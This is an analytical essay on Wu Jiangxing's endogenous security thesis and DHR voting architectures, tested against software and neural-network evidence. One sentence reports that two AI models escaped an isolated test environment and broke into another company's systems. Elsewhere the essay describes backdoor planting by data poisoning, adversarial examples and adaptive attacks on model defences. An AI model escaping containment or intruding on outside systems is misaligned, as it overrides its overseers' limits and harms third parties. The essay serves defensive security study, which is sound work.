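# Wu Jiangxing's endogenous security thesis and its application to AI

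## The claim that flaws cannot be fully removed, from software to AI models

Wu Jiangxing (邬江兴) is a Chinese communications engineer who argues that every digital system has flaws that nobody can fully remove, and that security must therefore come from the way a system combines unreliable parts. He calls this endogenous safety and security (内生安全) because the protection comes from the system's own structure rather than from tools added afterwards. The design he proposes, dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR), runs several different components with the same function, compares their outputs and replaces suspect components. Wu first made this argument about networks and computers, and he and his colleagues have since extended it to AI models.

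The thesis claims both that flaws are permanent and that DHR is the right remedy for them. An engineer can accept the first claim and still prefer a different remedy, such as stricter permissions or a quick way to shut a system down. The case for permanence should therefore be assessed separately, before the architecture.

According to *Wu Jiangxing* (2023), a short biography from the Greater Bay Area Science Forum, Wu is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and president of the National Digital Switching System Engineering and Technological R&D Center (NDSC). His background is in telecommunications, and he was vice chairman of the communication technology expert group in the 863 Program, a Chinese state programme for high technology. He has won three first prizes and four second prizes in a national award. His first book on security, published in 2017, introduced mimic defence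 (拟态防御), his application of DHR to networks and computers. A volume on its principles followed in 2018, an English-language one in 2019 and *Endogenous Safety and Security in Cyberspace* in 2020. According to the Xinhua reporter 沈 (2026) in *第六届新一代通信网内生安全学术大会举行*, he released another book in December 2026, on the philosophical and mathematical principles of the subject.

### What counts as an endogenous security problem

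A vulnerability is a mistake in a system that an attacker can exploit. For example, a program might reserve memory for a name of 100 characters but never check that the name fits. An attacker who enters a longer name can overwrite the neighbouring memory and, with some skill, make the machine run commands of their choosing. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that somebody built on purpose. The usual response to both is to look for them and close them one at a time.

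In *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security*, Wu (2022) starts from the observation that an attack needs both an outside cause, the attacker, and an inside cause, the flaw. He calls the flaw an endogenous security problem. In the narrow sense, this is any unexpected function that hardware or software has besides its designed one, including side effects, vulnerabilities and even natural failures. The general sense adds functions that a designer deliberately included and hid from the user, such as backdoors and traps.

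These definitions are so broad that they cover both a worn-out component and a backdoor planted by a spy, and this breadth affects how much the argument can prove.

### Four grounds for permanence

Wu's first argument is philosophical. He quotes Hegel on contradiction as the root of all movement, and infers that every algorithm and every piece of equipment has a "dark side" along with its intended function. He gives two reasonable examples. Methods that find patterns in large datasets give skewed results if somebody pollutes the data. A blockchain, a shared ledger that relies on a majority of its participants, loses its protection if more than 51% of the machines contain a flawed commercial product.

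No principle about contradiction can show that a given program has an exploitable flaw. A pocket calculator gives off heat as a side effect, but this is a security problem only if the heat reveals something that somebody wants to know. Because the narrow definition covers every unexpected function, the claim that all systems have endogenous problems is nearly true by definition, and it does not establish how many of those problems are dangerous.

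Wu's next ground is empirical. He points to a statistical relation between the amount of code in a system and its number of vulnerabilities, and adds that complexity increases the number further. Few programmers would dispute this as a rule of thumb, but the ratio is an average over many programs and depends on how people write them. In *Rust in Android* (November 2025), Jeff Vander Stoep of Google reported that the company's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines (the overflowing name above is one of that kind). The estimate for code in Rust, a language designed to prevent such errors, was 0.2. Rust programs still have other kinds of flaw, but a several-thousandfold drop in one large class is hard to reconcile with any fixed proportion between code and flaws.

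Wu's third ground is that no existing theory or technique can eliminate the vulnerabilities that design defects cause, or check complex code completely. He could have supported this with Rice's theorem, a stronger result than any he cites. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. People can still prove things about particular programs, and such proofs exist.

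*A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, a Chinese paper of 2026, sorts safety problems into three levels by decidability. At the first level, the problems are decidable, and engineers can prove a system safe before they run it. At the second, they can confirm that a system is unsafe by observing an unsafe act, but they cannot confirm that it is safe, however long they watch. At the third, they are not guaranteed even to find a flaw. The taxonomy places every safety problem that engineering can solve at the first level, and holds that AI risks have not yet reached the third. It recommends supervising the system while it runs, through isolation, rollback, graded permissions and a kill switch. The paper's view of what proof cannot do is close to Wu's, but its remedy is quite different.

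Software with a mathematical proof of correctness is the best counterexample to the checking argument. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues described seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to memory and devices. Their computer-checked proof shows that its 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires, so the code has no flaws relative to that specification. The proof also rules out whole classes of vulnerability, including buffer overflows.

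Wu's side has good replies, which concern the specification, hardware and tools that the code depends on. The specification may be wrong or incomplete. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified parts met unverified ones. The Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, made public in 2018, let attackers read secrets even when the software was correct. The supplier of a tool can also be malicious. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source.

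The counterexample only partly refutes Wu's claim, which is too strong for components but holds for whole systems. Proof removes flaws from a component, but risk remains in the assumptions behind the proof. People can inspect these assumptions one by one, and the list is much shorter than the code of an ordinary operating system, which runs to tens of millions of lines.

The last ground for the claim is supply chains. Wu observes that a modern product passes through separate chains of design, tools, production, support and service, and that each link gives somebody a chance to plant a backdoor. He thinks it almost impossible for one country to control all of them. A 2024 case supports his point. A contributor to XZ Utils, a free compression tool present in many Linux systems, added a backdoor after about two years of useful work on the project. A Microsoft engineer found it only because logins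 had become half a second slower. Long chains create opportunities for backdoors but do not prove that a given product contains one. This ground is also economic, while the others are technical, because a state or a company can shorten its chains if it is willing to pay. Still, a buyer usually cannot know whether a product has a backdoor, which for a defender may be nearly as bad as having one.

### Permanent flaws and rare flaws

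Even if flaws cannot all be removed, engineers may be able to make them rare enough. Wu writes that a "non-toxic and sterile" cyberspace is out of reach. Operating theatres are not perfectly sterile either, but cleaning removes enough bacteria to make infections uncommon. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事* (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026) reports that several scholars at a Beijing forum in July 2026 took a similar view of AI. They said that absolute safety is hard to achieve, and that the goal is to lower the risk as far as possible and build defences that people can control.

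Wu answers this with the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Unlike bacteria, which land at random, an attacker searches for flaws, needs only one, and may be the only person who knows of it, so a defender cannot infer the danger from a failure rate. This seems to be the real weakness of the overly simple arithmetic, and it means "rare" has to be defined differently when someone is looking for flaws.

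Having few flaws gives little assurance if one is easy to find, so security should be measured by the effort needed to find a flaw.

That cost fell sharply in 2026. In November, the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's count of software vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by the middle of the month. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled. Maintainers have trouble keeping up. Infosecurity Magazine reported that month that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, and 4,866 more that had been sent to the software's maintainers.

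The surge supports Wu on one point, that ordinary checking had missed many flaws, since many of these were in code that people had already reviewed and shipped. It does not show that the supply of flaws is endless, because the count of discoveries could look the same if the supply were finite. Testing this would require searching the same unchanged code repeatedly with equally strong tools to see whether serious flaws kept turning up.

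Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, said in September 2026 that AI models' new ability to find flaws had broken the logic of defence by patching, according to 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). You Xiaohu, who directs Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, went further at the December conference that 沈 covered, and called for mimic defence and related techniques to be the core of the response. The trouble with patching is real, but it supports memory-safe languages, formal proof and faster repair as much as it supports Wu's architecture.

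### From software to AI models

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, gets its behaviour from millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, changes these numbers little by little until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. So when a network mistakes a stop sign for something else, there is no line of code that a programmer could correct.

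*On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* (Huang, Zheng and Shang, 2023), a paper from Wu's centre and Fudan University, applied the idea of endogenous problems to AI systems. "Common" problems lie in the software and hardware that a model runs on, and any computer system can have them. "Individual" problems lie in the model itself and include adversarial examples, backdoors and data poisoning. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the model get it wrong. A backdoor is a hidden function that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. Data poisoning is tampering with the training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing.

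*Harnessing dynamic heterogeneous redundancy to empower deep learning safety and security* (Zhang, Chen and Huang, October 2024) contains the fullest statement of the claim. Wu is a co-author, credited with theoretical guidance and help with the writing. Several of the other co-authors work at NDSC or Purple Mountain Laboratories.

There is plenty of evidence for common problems. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 review by the Chinese security company 360, which found more than 150 vulnerabilities in seven machine-learning frameworks and over 200 more in their supply chains. They also wrongly present Meltdown and Spectre as flaws in Nvidia's graphics chips. The flaws were in central processors, and Nvidia's part was to update its driver software. This error does not affect the general point, because a model runs on ordinary computers and inherits their flaws. Everything above about software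 therefore applies equally to AI models, and with the same limits.

Individual problems need a separate argument, and the paper offers two. The first is that a new attack has followed each defence in the field's history. Later work by Milad Nasr and colleagues supports this. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), they adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The second argument is that training on a limited set of examples can approach a full grasp of the world but never reach it.

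Neither a run of broken defences nor limited data proves that the flaws are permanent. Past failures are a reason to distrust the next defence, but they do not show that it must fail, and a model trained on limited data can still be safe against a specified attack. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how to certify, with high probability, that no change below a set size will alter a classifier's output for a given image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier was both correct and certified for 49% of the test images at one small size of change. This guarantee is the neural counterpart of seL4's but much weaker, because it fails for about half the images and does not cover a sticker on a road sign. Zhang and colleagues also define the problems cautiously, attributing them to the fact that the theory and technology of deep learning "have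 not yet been perfected". That wording describes a stage of development rather than a permanent condition.

### The three inabilities

Wu explains the individual problems by what he calls the three inabilities (三不可) of AI models. In a 2024 speech he described them as "genetic defects", as 张 (2024), in *能否用AI防范AI?*, reported. At another conference that summer he called the individual problems the greatest obstacle to the wider use of AI, and 马 (2024), in *全球蓝屏”事件发出预警,AI时代网络安全威胁有多大?*, recorded his account of each inability:

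- 不可解释 (non-interpretability): a model picks up regularities from data in training, but nobody knows quite how it works, so a fault is hard to locate.
- 不可判识 (non-recognizability): the quality of the training data directly affects what the model concludes.
- 不可推论 (non-inferability): a model usually cannot understand or judge things outside its experience.

The English paper calls the last of these "non-identifiability" in the abstract and "non-inferability" in the body. The second term fits the Chinese. Related lists exist elsewhere in China. In *Before Ethical Thoughts*, a philosophical article from Wuhan University, Xu names data dependence, bias and the black box as innate technical defects of machine learning. Xu says people should understand these defects as technical matters before they pass moral judgement.

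AI models are no longer entirely uninterpretable, so a fair version of Wu's phrase would be "mostly not interpretable yet". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced some of the internal steps behind a model's answers. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model formed an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers tested this by swapping in the representation of California, the answer became "Sacramento". But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In September 2026, according to 央视新闻, the regulator still considered AI's reasoning opaque and its faults hard to locate and correct quickly.

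Non-recognizability conflates two ideas. One is that bad data makes a bad model, and recent evidence supports Wu on this. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers). Training on far more clean text did not protect the larger models.

The other idea, which Zhang and colleagues explain, is that a model cannot tell whether its own output is right or wrong, fair or biased. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University made a related argument at the conference Ma covered, saying that errors are bound to occur because people demand varied output from generative AI. Adam Kalai and colleagues disagreed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They traced many false statements to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance, which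 developers can change. Outside checks also help, at least when a question has a checkable answer. No such check exists for whether an output is fair, so Wu's point still largely holds there.

Non-inferability has held up worst. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that deep learning models "do not actually generate new knowledge" and only extract patterns from known data. That claim is now out of date. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Nobody had that proof before, so no training data contained it. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.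 The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The paper also argues that deep learning cannot infer the existence of unknown threats from existing knowledge, and so cannot solve its own security problems. The vulnerability figures for 2026 count against the premise, since AI found many flaws that the software's makers had missed. A weaker claim still holds: finding many unknown flaws does not guarantee finding them all, and searching software code does not reveal what a neural network will do in a situation nobody has tried. 招 and colleagues reported that OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging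 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI大模型重构安全攻防* (胡, 2026) reports that Wu Shizhong, another member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, now ranks such internal risks above outside attack. However, by "endogenous" he means the model's unexplained, biased or unauthorised behaviour, and his remedy is calibration and alignment.

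## How the architecture is meant to work, and what the theory assumes

If some flaws will always remain, a designer can still try to prevent any one of them from determining the whole system's behavior. DHR attempts this by having an adjudicator compare the outputs of its components, which Wu calls executors.

### One request through the system

A name server, which looks up the numerical address behind a web address, is normally one program on one computer. *An Input-Aware Mimic Defense Theory and its Practice* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes five main parts of a DHR system: an input agent, a pool of executors, a scheduler, the set of executors online, and the adjudicator. In a DHR version, the pool might hold seven name servers, written by different people and running on different operating systems and processors. The scheduler puts three of them online, which it can do in 35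 ways, and keeps the rest in reserve.

A customer's request reaches the input agent, which copies it to all three executors. Each looks up the address separately. The adjudicator compares the results and returns the one most executors gave, so the system looks like a single server to the customer.

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in one executor to make it return the address of a fake bank. The other two executors lack the flaw and return the real address, so the adjudicator discards the fake one. It also reports the executor that disagreed to the scheduler, which can clean it or replace it from the pool without anyone needing to know what the flaw was. *A Review of Endogenous Security Research* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2024) describes a case of this kind.

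This is a differential-mode failure, which the adjudicator can detect because the outputs differ. If two of the three executors had returned the same fake address, the adjudicator would have accepted it. That would have been a common-mode failure, and Wu calls a successful attack of this kind an escape.

When no answer gets enough votes, the adjudicator can change its voting rule, or the controller can swap or clean executors, according to Wu's *Problems and solutions regarding generalized functional safety in cyberspace* (2022). The process then repeats until enough outputs match. The controller can also change executors on an outside instruction when nothing seems wrong.

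Mimic defence is named after the mimicry of animals such as the dead-leaf butterfly, because the system's changing make-up is supposed to mislead attackers similarly. In the mimic router that Liu and colleagues describe, one of seven executors handles outside traffic while others act as inspectors. The mimic web server varies its files, database scripts, server software and operating systems.

### The axiom and its source in flight control

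Wu bases the design on what he calls the relatively correct axiom (相对正确公理), which holds that everyone makes mistakes, but people who do the same task independently rarely make the same one. He adds that each person must usually succeed and that the people must not collude. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a related theorem in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time, and the voters err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

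The absence of collusion does not make errors independent, though. Two pupils who have never met can both forget to carry the one.

Wu sees the axiom at work in 1970s flight controllers, which used a design called the dissimilar redundant structure. Si, Wang and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Review of the Basic Theory of Mimic Defense* that separate teams write the programs for such a computer using different languages and tools, and that these run on different processors, so that one design mistake is less likely to disable every copy.

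An aircraft computer of this kind mainly has to survive accidents, while a server on the internet faces attackers who can study it. Si and colleagues point out that the longer a system stays the same, the more time an attacker has to learn its rules and try out attacks on it. Wu adds that an attack that worked once against a fixed set of executors will work again. He therefore keeps the variety and redundancy of the aircraft design but also makes the system change over time.

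Moving target defence, an earlier approach, keeps changing things such as network addresses to disrupt an attacker's preparations, but it does not compare parallel outputs. *Summary of research on mimic defense architecture design methods* (2024) presents DHR as an attempt to combine change, variety and redundancy.

### What a vote is worth

Much depends on whether the executors err independently. Suppose that three executors answer a yes/no question, and that each is wrong 1% of the time. Because there is only one wrong answer, any two executors that err together will outvote the third.

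If the errors are independent, the probability that exactly two executors are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297, where 3 is the number of possible pairs. The probability that all three are wrong is 0.01³ = 0.000001. The vote is therefore wrong with probability 0.000298, less than one-thirtieth of the error rate of a single executor.

Now suppose that a fifth of each executor's errors hit all three at once. These happen 0.2% of the time, and the vote never catches them. The remaining errors, at about 0.8% for each executor, are still independent:

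- shared errors: 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002
- two or three separate errors together: 3 × 0.008² × 0.992 + 0.008³ ≈ 0.00019
- total: about 0.0022, or 0.22%

So the vote is wrong about seven times as often as before, although no single executor has become less accurate. Adding executors barely helps. With five independent executors the error would fall to about 0.001%, but with the shared errors it stays at about 0.20%. Adding more can't bring it below the rate of shared errors, and the only way to lower that rate is to make the executors fail on different inputs.

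The defender does better on questions with many possible wrong answers, because executors that err separately will often give different wrong answers. This reduces the second line of the sum but not the first.

### Independent authors, shared mistakes

Experiments are needed to measure how large the shared part is in practice. The obvious source of evidence is N-version programming, a 1970s technique in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between the results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

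Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and the specification had already been through an earlier experiment that exposed its ambiguities. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that shared tests would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

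Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, but the programs failed together far too often. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures. The actual count was 1,255. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them. Roughly half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but causes errors at a computer's limited precision.

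Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in theory why this can happen even when the programmers have no contact: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in ten is hard, and that each program fails on 10% of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program is then wrong 1% of the time overall. A two-of-three vote is wrong on 2.8% of the hard inputs, or 0.28% of all inputs, which is about nine times the rate if the programs failed independently. An attacker who sends only hard inputs raises the error rate to 2.8%.

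The experiment was limited to one problem and short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines. It also counted a failure whenever any of 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs that failed together had not always made the same error, and a vote might have caught some of these cases. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the result, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded that voting might still work, perhaps with more versions, but that it could be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts.

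In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the test with programs written by AI. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

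Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounts for over half of the 387, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. The groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, and the worst failed 419 times. Voting removed the stray errors but left one shared mistake almost untouched, which looks much like the floor in the calculation above.

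So the axiom is a reasonable rule of thumb with an unknown exception rate. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. The experiments would take too long. Testing one machine for a billion hours, to check for a failure rate of one in a billion hours, would take about 114,000 years.

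### Can change make up for similarity?

Wu accepts that sufficiently different executors are expensive to build and maintain, but argues that DHR needs less difference than the aircraft design because the executors online keep changing. The pool can contain some shared vulnerabilities, he writes, if the scheduler selects or rebuilds the executors suitably. An attack that works on one combination may fail on the next. An attacker may even have to exploit the same flaw differently if one executor sits behind a firewall and another runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for suspect programs.

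This is a good reply when only a few executors share the flaw. If two executors in a pool of six share it, and the scheduler draws three at random for each attempt, both are online in 4 of the 20 possible draws. An attack therefore succeeds 20% of the time, whereas it would succeed every time against a fixed system that included both. In 12 draws only one of them is online, so the attack fails and causes a disagreement that warns the defender. In the remaining 4 neither is online and nothing happens.

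But if all six executors share the flaw, every draw is vulnerable and rotation doesn't help. Wu also concedes that DHR lacks the desired effect when a shared flaw in the application software does not depend on the executor's surroundings and the damage stays within that application. He says engineers must find and block such flaws by other means.

Rotation also needs care in the cases between these two. Fu and colleagues say that schedulers usually choose executors that share few vulnerabilities within a set, but ignore whether the same vulnerabilities carry over to the next set. They propose taking the previous set into account when choosing replacements. In their simulations, an attack on the improved system was about a twelfth as likely to succeed as one on the best existing design.

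Change therefore reduces the need for variety but does not remove it, because change can spread a small amount of variety over time but cannot create any.

### Borrowing from Shannon

Wu looks to communication theory for something more rigorous than a rule of thumb. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem of 1948 concerns messages sent over a line that corrupts some symbols at random. Each line has a capacity, C, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. For any rate R below C and any target error probability above zero, some code with long enough blocks can transmit at rate R with an error probability no higher than the target.

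Wu compares the architecture to an error-correcting code. He treats an attack as noise, the adjudicator as the decoder, and the executors as parallel channels, which he calls meta-channels. A simple code of this kind sends every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, which is the same calculation as the two-of-three vote.

*Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security* states two existence theorems on this basis. The first assumes that noise arrives at random and that the channels have no memory, so earlier events do not affect later errors. For any chosen ε, if R is below C and the number of meta-channels n′ is large enough, there exist a set of 2^(n′R) codewords and a decoding rule that keep the error probability below ε. As Wu says, these are the same conditions as Shannon's. The theorem therefore adds little about attackers.

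The second theorem is meant to deal with attackers who learn from each attempt. Such an attacker gives the channel a memory, since one success makes the next more likely. Wu argues that feedback and the replacement of executors erase this memory, so that failures become random again. The channel's capacity C(t) now varies with time, and the error can be made as small as desired as long as the rate R(t) stays below C(t) and there are again enough meta-channels. The full proofs are in his 2020 book.

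Both theorems assume that the noise arrives at random, but it is disputed whether a deliberate attack can count as random noise. Replacing an executor removes whatever the attacker planted in it, but the attacker still remembers what worked. An attacker who knows an input that fools every executor can corrupt all the channels at once, at any time. Adding more channels would not help then, just as five executors were hardly better than three in the calculation.

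"Large enough" is also a problem because the theorems do not give a number, and the mimic router has seven executors in its pool. Shannon's result was also striking because the rate can stay fixed while the errors shrink, whereas a system that makes every executor compute the whole answer must repeat the full computation for each executor it adds.

An existence result shows that a good enough design is possible under its assumptions, but certifying a particular router requires measuring how often its executors fail together under attack. *Modelization and analysis of dynamic heterogeneous redundant system* (2022) is more useful for this because it describes security partly by the rate at which executors share vulnerabilities, which a tester could at least try to estimate.

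### The strong claims and the admission

In the paper with the theorems, Wu writes that attacks through zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the maker does not yet know about), backdoors, viruses or trojans are "ineffective in principle" against a system with endogenous security. He adds that the defence needs no prior knowledge of the attacker, and that an escape, if one succeeds, may happen only once. But he also says it is impossible to prevent common-mode escape completely.

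These statements are consistent only if the first is about differential-mode attacks, as the surrounding passage suggests. The first is then nearly true by definition, because if an attack makes one executor disagree with the majority, that executor is outvoted. This reasoning does not cover a zero-day flaw in code that all the executors use. Wu also calls the strong claims "expected" characteristics, so they are better read as design goals than as findings.

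The claim about prior knowledge is fairer. An adjudicator does not need a list of known attacks, as traditional antivirus software does, and this is a real advantage against new attacks. But the defender does need to know how the executors resemble each other, which can be just as hard to learn. Wu also lists password cracking, stolen certificates and serious flaws in the communication protocol as outside the scope of the design.

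The weakest claim is that an escape can happen only once. Wu reasons that any remaining disagreement triggers the feedback, which changes the executors until the escape ends. But if two of three executors give the same wrong answer, a simple majority rule will mark the healthy one as the suspect. If all three give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement, and the escape lasts until the next scheduled change. Even a single escape may be enough for an attacker to steal a database.

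### The adjudicator, awkward outputs and cost

Wu criticises conventional products for ignoring "whether the added security components themselves are secure". His adjudicator, input agent and scheduler are also hardware and software, so the same question applies to them. *A Decentralized Voting Algorithm for Increasing Dependability* notes that a system with a single voter is only as dependable as that voter, and that a more complex voter is more likely to fail. The natural remedy is to keep the adjudicator small enough that engineers could prove it correct, as others did with the seL4 kernel, but the design would then depend on formal proof for its most sensitive component.

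A small adjudicator is enough when correct outputs match exactly, but often they don't. Two healthy web servers may put different times on the same page or list the same items in a different order. Rounding can also make correct programs appear to disagree. After this happened in an earlier experiment, Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing decimals. In *Diversity and Adjudication*, Boiten (2015) says the central question for such systems is how to get a single result from several outcomes that may differ.

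For tasks like these, someone has to decide which differences matter. A strict rule raises false alarms and removes healthy executors, while a loose one can miss attacks. Some older systems could use strict rules because they had a safe state to fall back on. In the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between two flap-control programs disconnects the system, and the crew turns to backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement turns the signals red. But if a web server stopped whenever its executors disagreed, an attacker could easily shut it down.

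Comparing outputs also misses anything that doesn't change them. An attacker can copy data from one executor without causing any disagreement, and each extra executor that holds the data is another place to steal it from. Liu and colleagues say that DHR cannot at present guarantee the confidentiality of information in transit, and suggest combining it with encryption.

Keeping different executors in step also adds overhead. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Executer Synchronization in Highly Reliable Information System with Dissimilar Redundancy Architecture*, call synchronization a hard problem for every system of this kind. They list 33 designs, with overheads from about 1% to more than 2,000 times the original running time, measured on different tests. Several designs that compare every request a program makes to its operating system have high rates of false alarms. The DHR switch in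 the list compares events at the application level, has a low false alarm rate, and adds less than 3 milliseconds. It is fast partly because it checks less often, so it doesn't detect what happens between checks.

Wu puts the extra cost of DHR at under 20% of the market price of commercial high-reliability products, depending on how many functions need protection. This figure does not measure what DHR would add to the cost of an ordinary server. Liu and colleagues still list two problems as open: finding enough suitable executors that really differ, and balancing redundancy against the cost of operation and maintenance. For example, a pool of seven name servers needs seven sets of updates and staff who understand all seven servers.

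## Experiments on neural networks

In the AI version of DHR, the executors are neural networks that do the same job. In a car that has to recognise a road sign, for example, the input agent sends the camera image to three classifiers, and the adjudicator takes a vote on their labels or averages the probabilities they assign. On an ordinary image the three should agree. An adversarial example aimed at one of them should leave the others right, or at least wrong in a different way, and the system responds to the disagreement by replacing a model.

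Zhang and colleagues look for variety in the training data, network structure and training method. They concede that different structures are not enough, because the networks still learn in similar ways and the same altered image can fool several of them. They hope an attacker will still struggle to get one chosen label from all the networks, because a change that fools one network often fools another, but into a different wrong label.

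Yanpei Liu and colleagues had found much the same pattern in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017), but when they built the altered image against several networks at once, their chosen label carried over far more often to a network they had not attacked. Even when the wrong labels differ, the adjudicator can only raise an alarm, and the car still can't identify the sign.

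### The safety space

The theoretical argument for combining models uses what the paper calls a safety space, the set of changes to an input that a model withstands. For an image x with the correct label l, and a classifier f, it is

S_f = {ρ : f(x + ρ) = l}

where ρ is a change to the image. An ensemble, a group of models that give one answer between them, has a safety space too. In the paper's formula, the members' probabilities for each label are added up, and a change is safe if the correct label has the highest total.

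Zhang and colleagues infer that overlaying several safety spaces produces a larger one. This can happen when models fail on different changes. For example, if three models vote and each fails on 30 of 100 possible changes, with no overlap, at least two models are right every time. The vote then withstands all 100 changes, although each model withstands only 70.

But suppose that one model withstands 90 of the changes, while the other two fail on the same 50 and give the same wrong label. Those two outvote the best model whenever they fail, so the vote withstands only 50 changes, and the owner would do better to use the best model alone.

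Averaging also allows one compromised model to override two healthy ones. Suppose two models give "stop" a probability of 60% and "speed limit" 40%, while a third, under attack, gives "stop" 1% and "speed limit" 99%. The averages are about 40% for "stop" and 60% for "speed limit", so the system chooses the wrong sign. The paper's claim that the system is unlikely to err unless most models reach the same wrong result is therefore true of a vote, but not of the averaging in its formula.

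### Attacks on one model

In most of the paper's image experiments, the researchers attack one member of the ensemble and measure how the attack affects the others. In the simplest experiment, they took about 10,000 photographs in five categories and processed them in 11 ways, such as by keeping only the edges or measuring texture. They then trained a separate network on each version, using the same structure for all of them (ResNet18, a standard image classifier).

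When one network was attacked, its accuracy collapsed, while at least one other stayed above 0.92. According to the text, accuracy fell below 0.01 while other networks stayed above 0.9, but the lowest figure in the accompanying table is 0.026. The table also shows that attacks often lowered the accuracy of other networks. After an attack on the network trained on local texture patterns, only four of the 11 networks had an accuracy of 0.8 or more, fewer than the six needed for a majority. Voting might still have worked, since a network below 0.8 may be right quite often, but the table gives no score for a vote.

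A second experiment did measure the accuracy of the combined answer. The researchers trained three networks on photographs in 100 categories, adding a penalty during training that pushed their weights (the adjustable numbers) apart. They attacked one network with a method that alters the image in small repeated steps. At the larger of two attack strengths, a single undefended network got 2.2% of the images right and the ensemble got 51.3%. Ensembles trained with two earlier diversity methods, DEG and ADP, scored 39.3% and 26.4%. On clean images, all four scored within about one percentage point of each other.

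That is a large gain, but the attacks made only tiny changes to the images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the larger strength of 0.005 is little more than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. A common benchmark for photographs allows changes of about 0.016. Against an attack that uses only the model's outputs, the new method barely beat DEG, at 75.8% to 75.5%.

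The clearest evidence for diversity comes from object detection, in which a model must both locate and name the things in an image. The researchers attacked the first of three detectors and compared an ordinary ensemble with one trained for diversity. The scores below are mean average precision (100 is perfect) on COCO, a standard collection of images of everyday scenes. DPAttack, TOG and DAG are published attacks on detectors.

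| Attack on the first detector | Ordinary: first detector | Ordinary: average of the other two | Ordinary: combined | Diverse: first detector | Diverse: average of the other two | Diverse: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 55.9 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| DPAttack | 19.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 21.3 | 33.5 | 37.6 |
| TOG | 2.6 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 2.2 | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| DAG | 17.0 | 19.6 | 22.7 | 16.4 | 47.0 | 43.6 |

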